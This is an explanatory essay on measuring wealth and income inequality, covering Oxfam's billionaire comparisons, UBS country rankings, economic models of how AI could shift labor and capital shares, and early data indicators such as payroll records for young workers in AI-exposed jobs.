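In *Inequality is worse than you think. And yes, we have the data*, Nick Galasso of Oxfam answered a similar complaint, that the comparison leaves out income, health care and education. He argued that these things matter but that Oxfam claims only to compare wealth. This is a fair reply about health care but a weaker one about future earnings, because Oxfam uses the comparison to talk about poverty, and earnings largely determine whether someone in debt is poor. Galasso also wrote that the figure is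 "meant to shock" and that no statistic is perfect.

Leaving out public pensions probably affects comparisons between rich countries much more than it affects the global count, since most of the world's poorest half live in countries where such pensions are small.

### Two sources and two dates

Oxfam takes the wealth of the rich from the *Forbes* list and the wealth of the poor from another source. Billionaires sometimes dispute the *Forbes* figures, but PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, considered the list a reasonable estimate when it checked the claim about 62 people. About ten months after Oxfam's report, 54 people were enough to reach the same total.

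Oxfam's comparison also mixes dates. For 2026, it used fortunes from November 2025 but combined the 2024 total for world wealth with the 2023 distribution, adjusting only for inflation. Billionaires' wealth had just risen by 16 percent in a year. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) estimates that total personal wealth rose by 10.8 percent in dollar terms in 2025. If the poorest half's wealth had grown that fast too, they would have had about $2.76 trillion, and it would have taken 13 or 14 people to match it. This is a small change compared with the effect of debt or purchasing power.

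Another of the 2026 statistics from Oxfam doesn't fit Oxfam's own data. Oxfam reports that a person in the richest 1 percent has 8,251 times as much wealth as a person in the poorest half. The shares it gives imply about 4,200 times, since the richest 1 percent hold 43.8 percent of wealth and the poorest 50 percent hold 0.52 percent. Oxfam seems to have divided the poorest half's wealth by the population of the whole world, which would halve their average.

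### How countries change places

UBS ranks 56 countries and territories by mean and by median wealth per adult. The US figures below come from Fortune (2026), and those for Switzerland and Belgium from IamExpat's *Switzerland tops 2026 UBS Wealth Report with $910K per adult*. The wealth Ginis are estimates for 2021 from Credit Suisse, which UBS took over in 2023. The last column follows the description of countries' positions in Econlife's *6 facts about global wealth* (2026).

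| Country | Mean wealth, 2025 | Median wealth, 2025 | Wealth Gini, 2021 | Income Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1st ($910,000) | 8th ($145,555) | 0.77 | – |
| United States | 2nd ($696,277) | 28th ($68,998) | 0.85 | Highest in the G7 |
| Belgium | 3rd or lower | 2nd ($277,166) | 0.60 | – |
| Sweden | 3rd or lower | 4th or lower | 0.88 | Among the lowest |
| Brazil | 3rd or lower | 4th or lower | 0.89 | Much higher than Sweden's |

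Americans are among the richest people in the world by mean wealth. The average in Western Europe is less than half as high (Yanatma, *Wealth per adult rankings*, 2026), and Britain ranks 20th with $292,808 per adult (Nairametrics, *Top 20 richest countries by average wealth per adult in 2026*, 2026). But the median Belgian has four times as much wealth as the median American. Sweden and Brazil have similar wealth Ginis but very different income Ginis.

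These positions are uncertain. AdvisorAnalyst's *The Global Wealth Report 2025 by UBS* gives the US median from UBS's previous report as $124,041, so the median appears to have fallen by 44 percent in a year when the mean rose. The drop more likely reflects a change in UBS's data or method than a collapse in middle-class wealth, which does not appear in the Survey of Consumer Finances. With a median of $124,041, the US would rank somewhere between ninth and 28th.

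Credit Suisse's wealth Ginis also changed sharply. Between 2019 and 2021, the Dutch figure fell from 0.90 to 0.75 and the Danish one from 0.84 to 0.74. Ownership doesn't change that much in two years. On the 2021 figure, Denmark is close to Finland and Austria, though writers often group it with Sweden as a country with very unequal wealth.

Exchange rates also affect where countries rank. UBS reports that wealth grew by 17.5 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2025 and by 8.5 percent in the Americas, partly because the dollar lost value. If the euro rises from $1.05 to $1.15, a Belgian with €200,000 goes from $210,000 to $230,000 without owning anything new.

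### Why Sweden looks so unequal

The usual explanation for high wealth inequality in Nordic countries is that most people there have less need to save. The state pays for much of their retirement, health care and education, and insures them against losing a job. Tenants with secure, affordable leases also have less reason to buy a home, which is the main asset of middle-class families in many countries.

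Consider two countries of ten households each. In both, nine households earn the same amount, and the tenth also owns a business worth $3 million. In the first country, every household has to save $300,000 for old age. In the second, each household pays higher taxes while working, receives a public pension worth $250,000, and saves only $50,000.

| | Private saving | Public pension |
|---|---|---|
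| Wealth of each ordinary household | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Wealth of the business owner | $3,300,000 | $3,050,000 |
| Mean wealth | $600,000 | $350,000 |
| Median wealth | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Wealth Gini | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The public pension makes the second country look poorer by both mean and median wealth, and much more unequal, although everyone can afford the same retirement. The two countries would be identical if ranked by income before taxes and pensions, and the two columns would also be identical if the pension counted as wealth.

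The high Swedish figure still reflects a real concentration of wealth. As with Social Security, ordinary households can't sell their pension rights or borrow against them, so the business owner in the second country owns 87 percent of the wealth that people there can spend or invest.

Part of the contrast may also come from how income is measured. Rich Norwegians and Swedes keep large profits in companies, where official figures miss them, so incomes in both countries may be somewhat less equal than they appear in the rankings.

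Europe has the lowest income inequality of the eight regions that the World Inequality Lab compares. Yet the average person in its richest tenth has nearly 200 times as much wealth as the average person in its poorest half. The ratio is over 520 in North America and Oceania, so even with its welfare states, Europe is less unequal than that region on this measure.

### Ownership, poverty and AI

Rankings by net wealth are most reliable on ownership at the top. In all three global estimates above, the richest 1 percent have between 37 and 50 percent of the world's wealth, and the poorest half have 2 percent or less. No plausible treatment of debts or currencies comes close to reversing that gap. Wealth has also grown fastest at the very top, with billionaires' wealth growing by about 8 percent a year over the past three decades, compared with 3.4 percent for the poorest half and 2.9 percent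 for the richest tenth, according to the World Inequality Lab. In relative terms, the poorest half therefore gained slightly on the richest tenth but fell far behind billionaires.

Large fortunes can also bring political power. Of 2,072 billionaires in a 2023 database, 74 (3.6 percent) held national political office. Oxfam America's *Billionaires 4,000 times more likely to hold political office than ordinary people* (2026) repeats Oxfam's comparison of this share with the share for the whole adult population. A comparison with other well-connected people, such as senior lawyers, would give a smaller ratio.

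Rankings by net wealth are much less informative about poverty. City AM's *Oxfam is peddling myths about wealth ahead of Davos* notes that the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 29.3 percent in 2000 to just over 10 percent while billionaires' real wealth rose by 840 percent. This is good evidence against the idea that billionaires can only gain if the poor lose, but it doesn't show that poverty fell as fast as it could have. Oxfam Canada's *Your questions answered* (2017) argues that the rules that allow extreme wealth also cause poverty, and Galasso wrote that 700 million more people would have escaped poverty if governments had acted on inequality. Settling this disagreement requires evidence about what would have happened under different policies, which a count of billionaires doesn't provide.

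For people with little wealth, a fixed threshold is more informative. Fortune, citing the UBS data, reports that the proportion of adults with less than $10,000 fell from nearly 75 percent in 2000 to just over 41 percent. Inflation probably explains some of that drop, if the threshold stayed at $10,000 throughout. The same report found that median wealth fell in most of the 56 markets in 2025 even though average wealth rose.

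Oxfam America links some of the gains of the super-rich to AI-related shares. Elon Musk, Larry Page, Larry Ellison and Jeff Bezos, who all made their money mainly in technology companies, had $1.24 trillion in November 2025, almost half the total for the top 12. Changes in their companies' share prices can therefore change Oxfam's count of how many of the richest people it takes to match the wealth of the poorest half. *Forbes* put Musk's fortune at $482.5 billion. If it had been $668 billion, the later Bloomberg estimate, and nothing else had changed, the count would have fallen from 12 to 11 with no change in the wealth of the poorest half.

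The count could also fall if AI pushes office workers in rich countries into debt. An American who loses her job to AI, uses up her savings and lives on credit cards would join the poorest half of the world, and her debt would reduce that half's total wealth. A farmer in Kenya who uses a free AI service to save part of his harvest might eat better but have no more wealth at the end of the year. Readers could not recognize either change from a headline about 12 billionaires.

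## How could AI move each measure, and why might they move apart?

AI could change how much workers earn, which workers earn the most, what owners earn and what their assets are worth. Each of these changes affects a different measure, so AI could narrow one kind of inequality while widening another. In economists' models, the results depend mainly on how easily AI replaces people and who owns it.

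### How firms divide work between people and AI

Most of these models treat production as a list of tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Suppose an insurer handles every claim in six steps. A clerk costs $30 for any step. AI costs $2 for the easiest step and twice as much for each harder one, so the six steps would cost $2, $4, $8, $16, $32 and $64. The insurer uses AI for the first four steps and clerks for the last two, so a claim costs $30 for AI plus $60 for clerks, or $90. If the price of AI halves, AI also takes over the fifth step, and a claim costs $31 for AI plus $30 for a clerk, or $61. The example follows the model in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), a study from the International Monetary Fund.

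The clerks' share of the cost falls from 67 to 49 percent. Economists call this loss of work to machines the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Claims now cost a third less to handle, so the insurer can cut its prices and sell more policies. It would have to handle twice as many claims to keep all its clerks. Customers may also spend their savings on other things, which could create jobs elsewhere.

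Economists summarize these choices across a whole economy with the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent fall in the price of AI relative to labor leads firms to use 2 percent more AI per hour of work.

### Two thresholds

More AI lowers the labor share if this elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. In between, wages rise while the labor share falls. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives both thresholds from this production function:

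Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φA)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, K is physical capital, H is hours of work, A is the stock of AI, φ is AI's productivity, α is the share of income that goes to physical capital, and σ is the elasticity. Let s be AI's share of the income that labor and AI earn together. If the stock of AI grows by 1 percent while hours and physical capital stay the same, the percentage changes are:

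- output: (1 − α)s
- labor share: −ρs
- hourly wage: (1 − α − ρ)s

The average wage equals output per hour times the labor share, so the change in the wage is the sum of the changes in those two. The labor share falls if ρ is positive (σ above 1), and the wage falls if ρ is greater than 1 − α (σ above 1/α).

Wabenga Yango sets α at 0.33, so the wage threshold is 1/0.33 = 3.03. The elasticity is 2 and s is 0.206, which gives a labor share of 53 percent. A 10 percent increase in the stock of AI then has these effects:

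1. Output rises by 10 × 0.67 × 0.206 = 1.38 percent.
2. The labor share falls by 10 × 0.5 × 0.206 = 1.03 percent, or about half a percentage point.
3. The wage rises by 1.38 − 1.03 = 0.35 percent.

The rental price of AI also falls by about 4.7 percent, so its owners' income rises by about 5 percent rather than 10. The table applies the same formulas to other elasticities, with s still at 0.206.

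| Elasticity | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1.38% | +1.37% | +2.75% |
| 1 | +1.38% | 0 | +1.38% |
| 2 | +1.38% | −1.03% | +0.35% |
| 3.03 | +1.38% | −1.38% | 0 |
| 5 | +1.38% | −1.65% | −0.27% |

Direct estimates of the elasticity for AI are scarce. For capital in general, Wabenga Yango cites estimates of 0.4 to 0.7, and one of about 1.3 from Karabarbounis and Neiman. All of these are far below 3, which suggests that wages won't fall. They also give little reason to expect a lower labor share, because most are below 1, and at those values more AI would raise the labor share.

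These estimates also describe the machines and software of past decades. An AI agent that can handle a customer's whole request is a much closer substitute for a call center worker than a better phone system is. If AI can do entire jobs, the elasticity could exceed 3, at least in some occupations. The wage threshold could also be lower than 3. It would be 2.5, for example, if physical capital took 40 percent of income.

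### Can a lower labor share raise wages?

If workers produce $100 an hour and receive 60 percent of it, they earn $60. If automation raises output to $120 an hour and cuts their share to 55 percent, they earn $66. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that rich countries are in this position. They prove that in a competitive economy, the labor share that gives the highest average wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. Using data for the US from 1954 to 2019 and for 11 other countries since 1995, they estimate that the actual labor share is above that level in all 12 countries.

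Autor and Kausik estimate that a 1 percent fall in the US labor share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share produced about 16 percent of real wage growth over the period. Wabenga Yango adds AI to an economy whose technology stays the same, while Autor and Kausik change the technology itself. Their result therefore doesn't require an elasticity above 1, and they estimate the elasticity at 0.92 for the US.

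Their general argument is sound, but the size of the effect is doubtful because it depends on the units they use for capital. In the simplest version of their model, output per hour is proportional to k^(1−λ), where k is capital per hour and λ is the labor share. Suppose each hour of work uses $200 of capital and λ falls from 0.60 to 0.55. With k measured in dollars, output rises by 30 percent (200^0.05 = 1.30). With k measured in thousands of dollars, output falls by 8 percent (0.2^0.05 = 0.92).

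Autor and Kausik also note that their result assumes competition. If companies use market power to take a larger share, wages fall with no gain in output to offset the loss. Barkai found that pure profits rose as the labor share fell, which suggests that market power explains some of the US decline.

The average wage can also rise while some workers suffer large losses. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three groups. Wages fall for workers who compete with AI, such as customer service agents and routine coders. Wages grow in line with GDP for those who neither compete with AI nor build it, such as teachers and doctors. Wages grow faster than GDP for the engineers and researchers who build AI.

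The gap between AI builders and the workers AI replaces depends only on AI's productivity, however many people are in each group. While AI is still taking over tasks, the ratio of their wages is proportional to

(AI productivity)^(1/c)

where c is the builders' share of the cost of producing AI. If c is one half, doubling AI's productivity makes the builders' relative wage four times as high.

In this model, people produce everything, including the AI, so under competition the labor share stays at 100 percent no matter how far apart wages move. If one company controls AI, it raises the price, which slows adoption and leaves the wage gap narrower than under competition. But the company also makes a profit, which lowers the labor share. Monopoly therefore looks more equal than competition when measured by wages, but worse for workers when measured by the labor share.

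### How automation builds fortunes

A one-time increase in profits would raise owners' incomes, but a lasting increase in the return on wealth also makes large fortunes grow faster. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, built a model around this second effect. In their model, a household can lose its whole fortune at any time, with a chance of 4.5 percent a year. This stands for events such as an heir spending an inheritance, and it keeps wealth from concentrating without limit. In the basic version of the model,

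return on wealth − discount rate = p × θ × net capital share

Here p is a household's yearly chance of losing its fortune. The discount rate measures households' impatience, and θ measures how reluctant they are to let their consumption change over time. With p at 4.5 percent and θ at 2, an increase in the net capital share from 20 to 30 percent raises the gap between the return and the discount rate from 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points. Households that keep their fortunes then accumulate wealth faster, which widens the gap between the top of the distribution and everyone else.

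This mechanism works only if people need a higher return to supply more capital. Many standard models assume that savers supply as much as firms want at a fixed long-run return. Under that assumption, automation raises investment until the return falls back to its original level, and workers eventually get all the gains. With the same automation as in Moll and colleagues' model, the results are very different, with income growing 10 to 18 percent at every level of income.

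They used the model to study US automation of routine jobs between 1980 and 2014. In the long run, real wages fall by 10 percent at the 25th percentile and rise by 7 percent at the 95th. Total income falls by 5 to 10 percent for the poorer half of households and rises by about 55 percent for the top 0.1 percent. Their index of inequality at the very top rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which is at least 70 percent of the increase in Piketty, Saez and Zucman's data. This means the richest tenth of the top 1 percent receives about 45 percent of that group's income, up from about 35 percent.

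These numbers are probably too high, because the simulation attributes the whole fall in the labor share to automation. Import competition, market power and business owners who relabel pay as profit explain part of the fall. But the return on wealth did rise. Moll and colleagues estimate an increase of 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even as interest rates on safe bonds fell.

### Narrower wage gaps, wider wealth gaps

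AI affects different workers than earlier automation did. In British data covering 28,588 workers, Rockall and colleagues found that about 60 percent of those at the 90th percentile of income work in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. They adapted Moll and colleagues' model to study how this would affect inequality between 2014 and 2048.

| Change in the model | Past automation | AI replaces workers | AI also makes some workers more valuable | The same, with extra productivity growth |
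|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini (points) | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Wealth Gini (points) | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +7.16 |
| Capital share (points) | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +12.2% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | +1.6% |

When AI only replaces workers, wages fall at the top and rise at the bottom. Wealth inequality still grows, because high earners own more shares and benefit from higher returns. For the highest earners, this extra capital income exceeds what they lose in wages. The third column shows what happens when AI helps people in some jobs more than it replaces them. Many of these jobs are well paid, so wage inequality barely falls.

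The wealth Gini rises by about 7 points in every column, mostly because Rockall and colleagues assume the same 5.5-point increase in the capital share each time, a figure they took from past automation. Their study estimates the effects of such an increase, but doesn't show that AI will cause one. Workers in their model can't lose their jobs or change occupation, so AI can hurt them only by lowering their pay.

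In a second version, firms choose how much AI to adopt, and they adopt more than in the first version because replacing well-paid workers saves more money. A 15 percent tax on capital then lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but also reduces output by 26.9 percent. That is a very large loss of output for such a tax, and its size depends heavily on how strongly adoption responds to cost.

### Who owns what, and who else they are

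Rockall and colleagues' results depend on high earners also being wealthy. A 28-year-old programmer with a large salary and no savings would lose wages without gaining from higher returns. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate this overlap from the other causes of inequality. Without taxes, foreign owners or a separate category for AI income, their formula is

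V(income) = L² × V(wages) + C² × V(capital income) + 2 × L × C × cov

L and C are the labor and capital shares. V is the variance of households' amounts after dividing each by the average, and cov is the covariance of wages and capital income, which is high if the same households have a lot of both. In the five-household economy from the start, where wages are 300 and capital income is 100:

1. Wages contribute 0.75² × 0.222 = 0.125.
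2. Capital income contributes 0.25² × 2.025 = 0.127.
3. The overlap contributes 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.567 = 0.213.

The total is about 0.46, and nearly half of it comes from the overlap. If A, the lowest-paid household, swapped assets with E, the highest-paid, the income Gini would fall from 0.37 to about 0.16. The labor share and the Ginis for wages and wealth would not change.

Growiec and colleagues also consider how AI could change the shares. If people remain necessary for some essential tasks, AI software's share of income rises for a while, then shrinks as human work becomes the bottleneck and earns more. Inequality then returns toward its old level. If AI can do every essential task, the labor share falls toward zero, and the distribution of capital alone determines the distribution of income. In the five-household economy, the income Gini would then be 0.68, the same as the wealth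 Gini. Over time, this income would go to the owners of chips and robots rather than the owners of AI software, because hardware would be the scarce input.

This scenario assumes that capital is no more concentrated than before. If Moll and colleagues are right that higher returns make wealth more concentrated, inequality would end up even higher.

Inequality measures could also fail to show a large loss if AI's owners are outside the population being measured. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country, such as the United Kingdom, that pays foreign companies for AI. In the simulation, these payments are about an eighth of output, and foreigners eventually own about 70 percent of the country's capital. The wealth Gini measures only how the wealth residents still own is divided among them. Growiec and colleagues point out that the same would happen if autonomous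 AI systems came to control part of the economy. Inequality among people could then fall while their combined share of income shrank.

The labor share also depends on whether firms buy AI from domestic or foreign companies. Suppose British firms produce £100 million of value added and pay £60 million in wages. They then replace £20 million of that labor with AI from an American company that charges the same amount. The fee is an import, so British value added drops to £80 million and the labor share to 50 percent. If the AI company were British and nearly all of the fee were profit, value added would still be £100 million and the labor share would be about 40 percent.

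### What happens to consumption

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) simulates two possible long-run outcomes for household consumption. Households in the model can't insure themselves against becoming less skilled, so they save as a precaution.

In the adverse scenario, automation removes much low-skilled work, makes older equipment obsolete and pushes people down into low-skilled jobs. Total consumption is 51 percent lower than without automation. In the favorable scenario, with larger productivity gains and less displacement, total consumption is 18 percent higher, but low-skilled households with little wealth still consume 17 percent less because their pay falls and they own almost nothing that gains value. Total consumption and consumption inequality could therefore rise together.

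Bayraktar chose the assumptions behind each scenario rather than estimating them. If the adverse scenario instead assumed that automation made it easier for people to move into skilled jobs, consumption would be nearly twice as high with the same amount of automation.

### Three changes to the five-household economy

The five-household economy can show how different effects of AI would move the measures. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. Wages start at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and only C, D and E own assets, worth 100, 400 and 1,500.

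- **Higher profits.** The return on assets rises from 5 to 7 percent, so capital income goes from 100 to 140. Wages stay the same, and all assets gain value in the same proportion.
- **Lower top wages.** AI replaces some of the work of the two best-paid households. D's wage falls from 80 to 72 and E's from 100 to 80, while capital income rises to 128.
- **One larger fortune.** Investors bid up the price of E's assets from 1,500 to 2,100. Nothing else changes.

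| | Start | Higher profits | Lower top wages | One larger fortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 400 | 440 | 400 | 400 |
| Labor share | 75% | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Wage Gini | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Income Gini | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Wealth Gini | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| E's share of wealth | 75% | 75% | 75% | 81% |

Higher profits raise income inequality because E receives three quarters of the extra capital income. The wealth Gini doesn't change, because everyone's assets have grown by the same percentage. No worker earns less, but A and B gain nothing from a 10 percent increase in total income.

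With lower top wages, the labor share falls just as far, but the income Gini stays the same. E loses 20 in wages and gains 21 from its assets. D, the upper-middle household, loses 8 and gains only 5.6, so it is worse off. Autor and Kausik write that a falling labor share necessarily means more inequality of income and wealth, but in this case neither the income Gini nor the wealth Gini changes.

One larger fortune directly affects only the wealth measures, and consumption would probably change little. Bayraktar cites a Federal Reserve estimate that households in the top fifth by income spend an extra 0.8 cents a year for each additional dollar of wealth, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else. At the lower rate, E would spend about $5,000 more a year, and the consumption Gini would rise from 0.29 to 0.30.

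### Which case is closest to the United States in 2025 and 2026?

US data through mid-2026 look most like the case of one larger fortune, because rising stock prices have pushed up the top 1 percent's share of wealth. Since the spring of 2026, corporate earnings have also grown much faster than pay, which somewhat resembles the case of higher profits, but tariffs and oil prices affected those figures too.

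There is little sign yet of lower top wages. The fall in top incomes in the Federal Reserve's latest survey happened before 2025, and smaller share sales probably explain part of it. In his July speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) saw little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy, but some evidence that it had made it harder for young people to enter certain jobs. He thought it impossible to predict whether AI would widen or narrow inequality.

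Bayraktar tried to place the US between the adverse and favorable scenarios. For every dollar of AI profit, he adds 1.6 cents of spending by shareholders and 0.5 cents of broad pay gains, then subtracts 2.5 cents of pay lost by workers exposed to AI. The result is −0.4 cents, and it would turn positive if the broad pay gains were above 0.9 cents. Both pay figures are assumptions, so the calculation shows which numbers economists need to measure rather than which scenario is happening.

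The labor share is 68 percent whether profits rise or top wages fall. Only data on individual households' wages and incomes can show which happened, and most of those data for 2026 won't be available until late 2027 or 2028. The models are also hard to test against recent data because they compare economies decades apart. Rockall and colleagues' forecast, for example, runs to 2048.

E's wealth could also rise before profits do. E's assets earn 75 a year, which is 5 percent of 1,500 but only 3.6 percent of 2,100. Investors might pay the higher price because they expect the assets to earn 105 eventually, which would restore the 5 percent return. If that happens and nobody else's income changes, the labor share will fall to 70 percent and the income Gini will rise to 0.40, perhaps years after the wealth Gini moved. If profits don't rise and the price drops back to 1,500, the wealth Gini will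 return to 0.68, and neither the labor share nor the income Gini will have changed.

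## Which indicators could show an AI-driven shift early?

If AI began to move income from workers to owners on a large scale, hiring and pay for young workers in jobs that AI can do would probably change first. Profits and payrolls in the industries that employ them would change next, followed by household incomes and finally the results of wealth surveys. Share prices move before all of these, but they reflect what investors expect to happen.

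A good early indicator is published quickly and revised little. Its movements must also be distinguishable from its usual ups and downs and traceable to AI. No US series does well on all four criteria.

### How long each series takes to arrive

The table orders the main series by how long they take to appear after the period they cover.

| Series | How often | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
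| Share prices | Daily | None | Record expectations |
| Job postings | Daily | About 1 week | A posting is not a hire |
| Wage growth by quartile | Monthly | About 2 weeks | Ranks workers by pay, not by occupation |
| Realtime Inequality | Monthly and quarterly | About 1 month | Splits new totals using older tax data |
| BLS labor share | Quarterly | 5 weeks | Revisions of about half a point |
| Payroll records (ADP) | Monthly | About 2 months | Cover only some firms |
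| DFA | Quarterly | 11 weeks | Project each group's share from the last SCF |
| Census income Gini | Yearly | 9 months | Leaves out capital gains and retained earnings |
| Labor share by major industry | Yearly | 11 months | One figure a year |
| SCF | Every third year | 21 months for income | Long gaps between surveys |
| Tax data | Yearly | About 2 years | Owners choose when to realize gains |

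Some frequently updated series could still show a shift late or miss it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta compares the same people's hourly pay twelve months apart and reports wage growth for each fourth of workers, from the lowest-paid to the highest-paid. It averages these figures over a year to reduce noise, so a sudden drop in pay growth at the top would take a year to show in full. Realtime Inequality, a website by Saez, Zucman and Thomas Blanchet, divides each new set of national accounts among households. Because it relies on older tax records to allocate the newest profits, it could miss a change in who owns the profitable companies.

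Data on single industries can be very late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 in November 2026. In August 2025, FRED's *Labor Share for Manufacturing* (2025), which covers makers of commercial and service machinery, ran only through 2022.

Suppose that in January 2027 employers in several industries halve their hiring of graduates because AI can do the work, and their profits rise. On current schedules, the evidence would arrive in this order:

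1. Job postings would drop by early February 2027.
2. Payroll records for January would be available around the end of March.
3. The labor share for the first quarter would come out in early May.
4. The Census Bureau would publish household incomes for 2027 in September 2028.
5. Labor shares by industry for 2027 would follow in November 2028.
6. The next SCF, with incomes for 2027, would come out in late 2029, at about the same time as the tax data.

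The DFA would have wealth figures for the first quarter of 2027 by June 2027, but these would be projections and would mostly reflect share prices.

### How long a trend takes to stand out

A series can arrive quickly and still take years to show a trend. Suppose the labor share drifts down by d points a quarter, while everything else that affects it adds random quarterly changes with a standard deviation of s points. After n quarters, the drift adds up to n × d. The random changes partly cancel out, so their typical total is only s × √n. If a drift stands out once it is twice as large as the typical random total, then n × d = 2 × s × √n, which gives

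n = (2s/d)²

The value of s comes from past changes in the labor share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics data published in November 2026 contain ten quarterly changes since the first quarter of 2024, during which the share fell by an average of 0.167 points a quarter and s was 0.3. But those quarters were unusually calm. The 2019 figures in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) and the 2014–15 figures in FRED contain eight more changes, for which s was 0.6.

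| Drift per quarter | Wait if s = 0.3 | Wait if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.167 points (the average since early 2024) | 13 quarters | 52 quarters |
| 0.25 points | 6 quarters | 23 quarters |
| 0.5 points | 1–2 quarters | 6 quarters |

Even with the lower value of s, the decline since early 2024 needs 13 quarters to stand out, and only ten have passed.

Detecting an AI effect takes even longer because the labor share was already falling. Prakken's estimate of an 8-point fall between 2000 and 2022 equals 0.091 points a quarter. If that decline would have continued anyway, only the remaining 0.076 points a quarter could be due to AI or anything else new. With s at 0.3, a drift that small takes 62 quarters to detect, or more than 15 years. The labor share can therefore give early warning of a very large shift, but not of a gradual one.

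The formula assumes that random changes don't reverse. If an oil shock lowers the share for a year and then fades, the wait is shorter than the formula suggests. Revisions make the wait longer. In March 2026, the series in FRED showed the labor share falling by 1.5 points between the first and fourth quarters of 2025. After the annual update in September, the fall over the same quarters was 0.7 points, so the update removed about half of a decline that could have been read as a sign of AI.

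### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some of the best early evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for one in six US workers. Economists at Stanford use its records to follow employment by age and occupation. They rank more than 730 occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the sample is 25,000 firms that used ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, these firms employed 4.6 million workers whose occupations were known.

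| Yearly change in employment since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Workers of all ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Workers aged 22–25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

At these rates, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 12 percent by April 2026, while the number in the least exposed rose by 7 percent. Young software developers and customer service workers lost many jobs, and young home health aides gained some. The decline has deepened since the researchers first reported it in 2025, and there are faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34.

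A change like this would barely affect the labor share. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the sample, and workers in the most exposed occupations made up 38.3 percent. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, the affected group was about 2.8 percent of all workers, and a 12 percent drop in its employment removes about 0.35 percent of all jobs. If these workers earn 60 percent of the average, total pay falls by about 0.2 percent. With output unchanged, the labor share then drops by roughly 0.1 points, a fifth of a typical revision.

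Hiring figures would show an AI-driven shift sooner than employment figures. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note on public AI data, cites early evidence that AI affects young workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs. Suppose 100,000 people aged 22 to 25 work in an occupation, and employers hire 40,000 a year to replace those who leave or turn 26. If hiring falls by a quarter, monthly hires drop immediately from about 3,300 to 2,500. Employment falls by less than 1 percent in the first month and by about 8 percent after a year.

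Starting pay should also move before average pay, because employers rarely cut the wages of people who already work for them. Stanford's update reports only employment, so a monthly series on starting pay by occupation would be useful.

### Is AI the cause?

Most of the disagreement is about why young workers in exposed occupations are losing ground. Many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home. The Stanford researchers write that their results hold after they control for remote work and interest rates and exclude the technology industry. But they also report that Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that exposure to remote work could explain the drop in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs. Employers might, for example, hire fewer beginners because training them remotely is harder.

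The starting date also matters. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, describes a surge in hiring in 2022. A comparison that begins in November 2022 therefore starts from a high point, and some of the decline may be a return to normal. Another study in Stanford's summary found that some early-career hiring trends may have begun before ChatGPT.

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for an effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, and found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. This is consistent with the payroll results, which also show only a modest difference for workers of all ages combined. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026), a report from the Economic Innovation Group think tank, explains that the survey covers about 65,000 households, too few to study groups such as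 young programmers. Estimates for broader groups are also noisy. In the data tables of the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 jumped from 6.0 to 7.2 percent between January and February 2024, while the overall rate rose from 3.7 to 3.9 percent.

The payroll sample, by contrast, is large, but it includes only firms that stayed with ADP for five years, so it leaves out companies founded since 2021. If new AI companies hire many young people, the sample misses those jobs.

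Entry-level jobs may not be the right ones to watch. Equitable Growth's *Tracking new research on artificial intelligence and its impact* describes a University of Maryland study in which firms that invested in AI hired more junior workers and fewer middle managers. A University of Navarra study, however, found that the share of junior positions shrank as firms' exposure to generative AI rose. Researchers should therefore track several levels of seniority.

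How people use AI is a more specific indicator. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks that make up each occupation. It separates automation, where users hand over a whole task, from augmentation, where they work on it with the AI. A Stanford study found that young workers' employment fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where a larger share of use was automation, but found no clear relationship with augmentation. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, and remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern. However, the index covers only Claude users, and Anthropic, which compiles it, also sells Claude.

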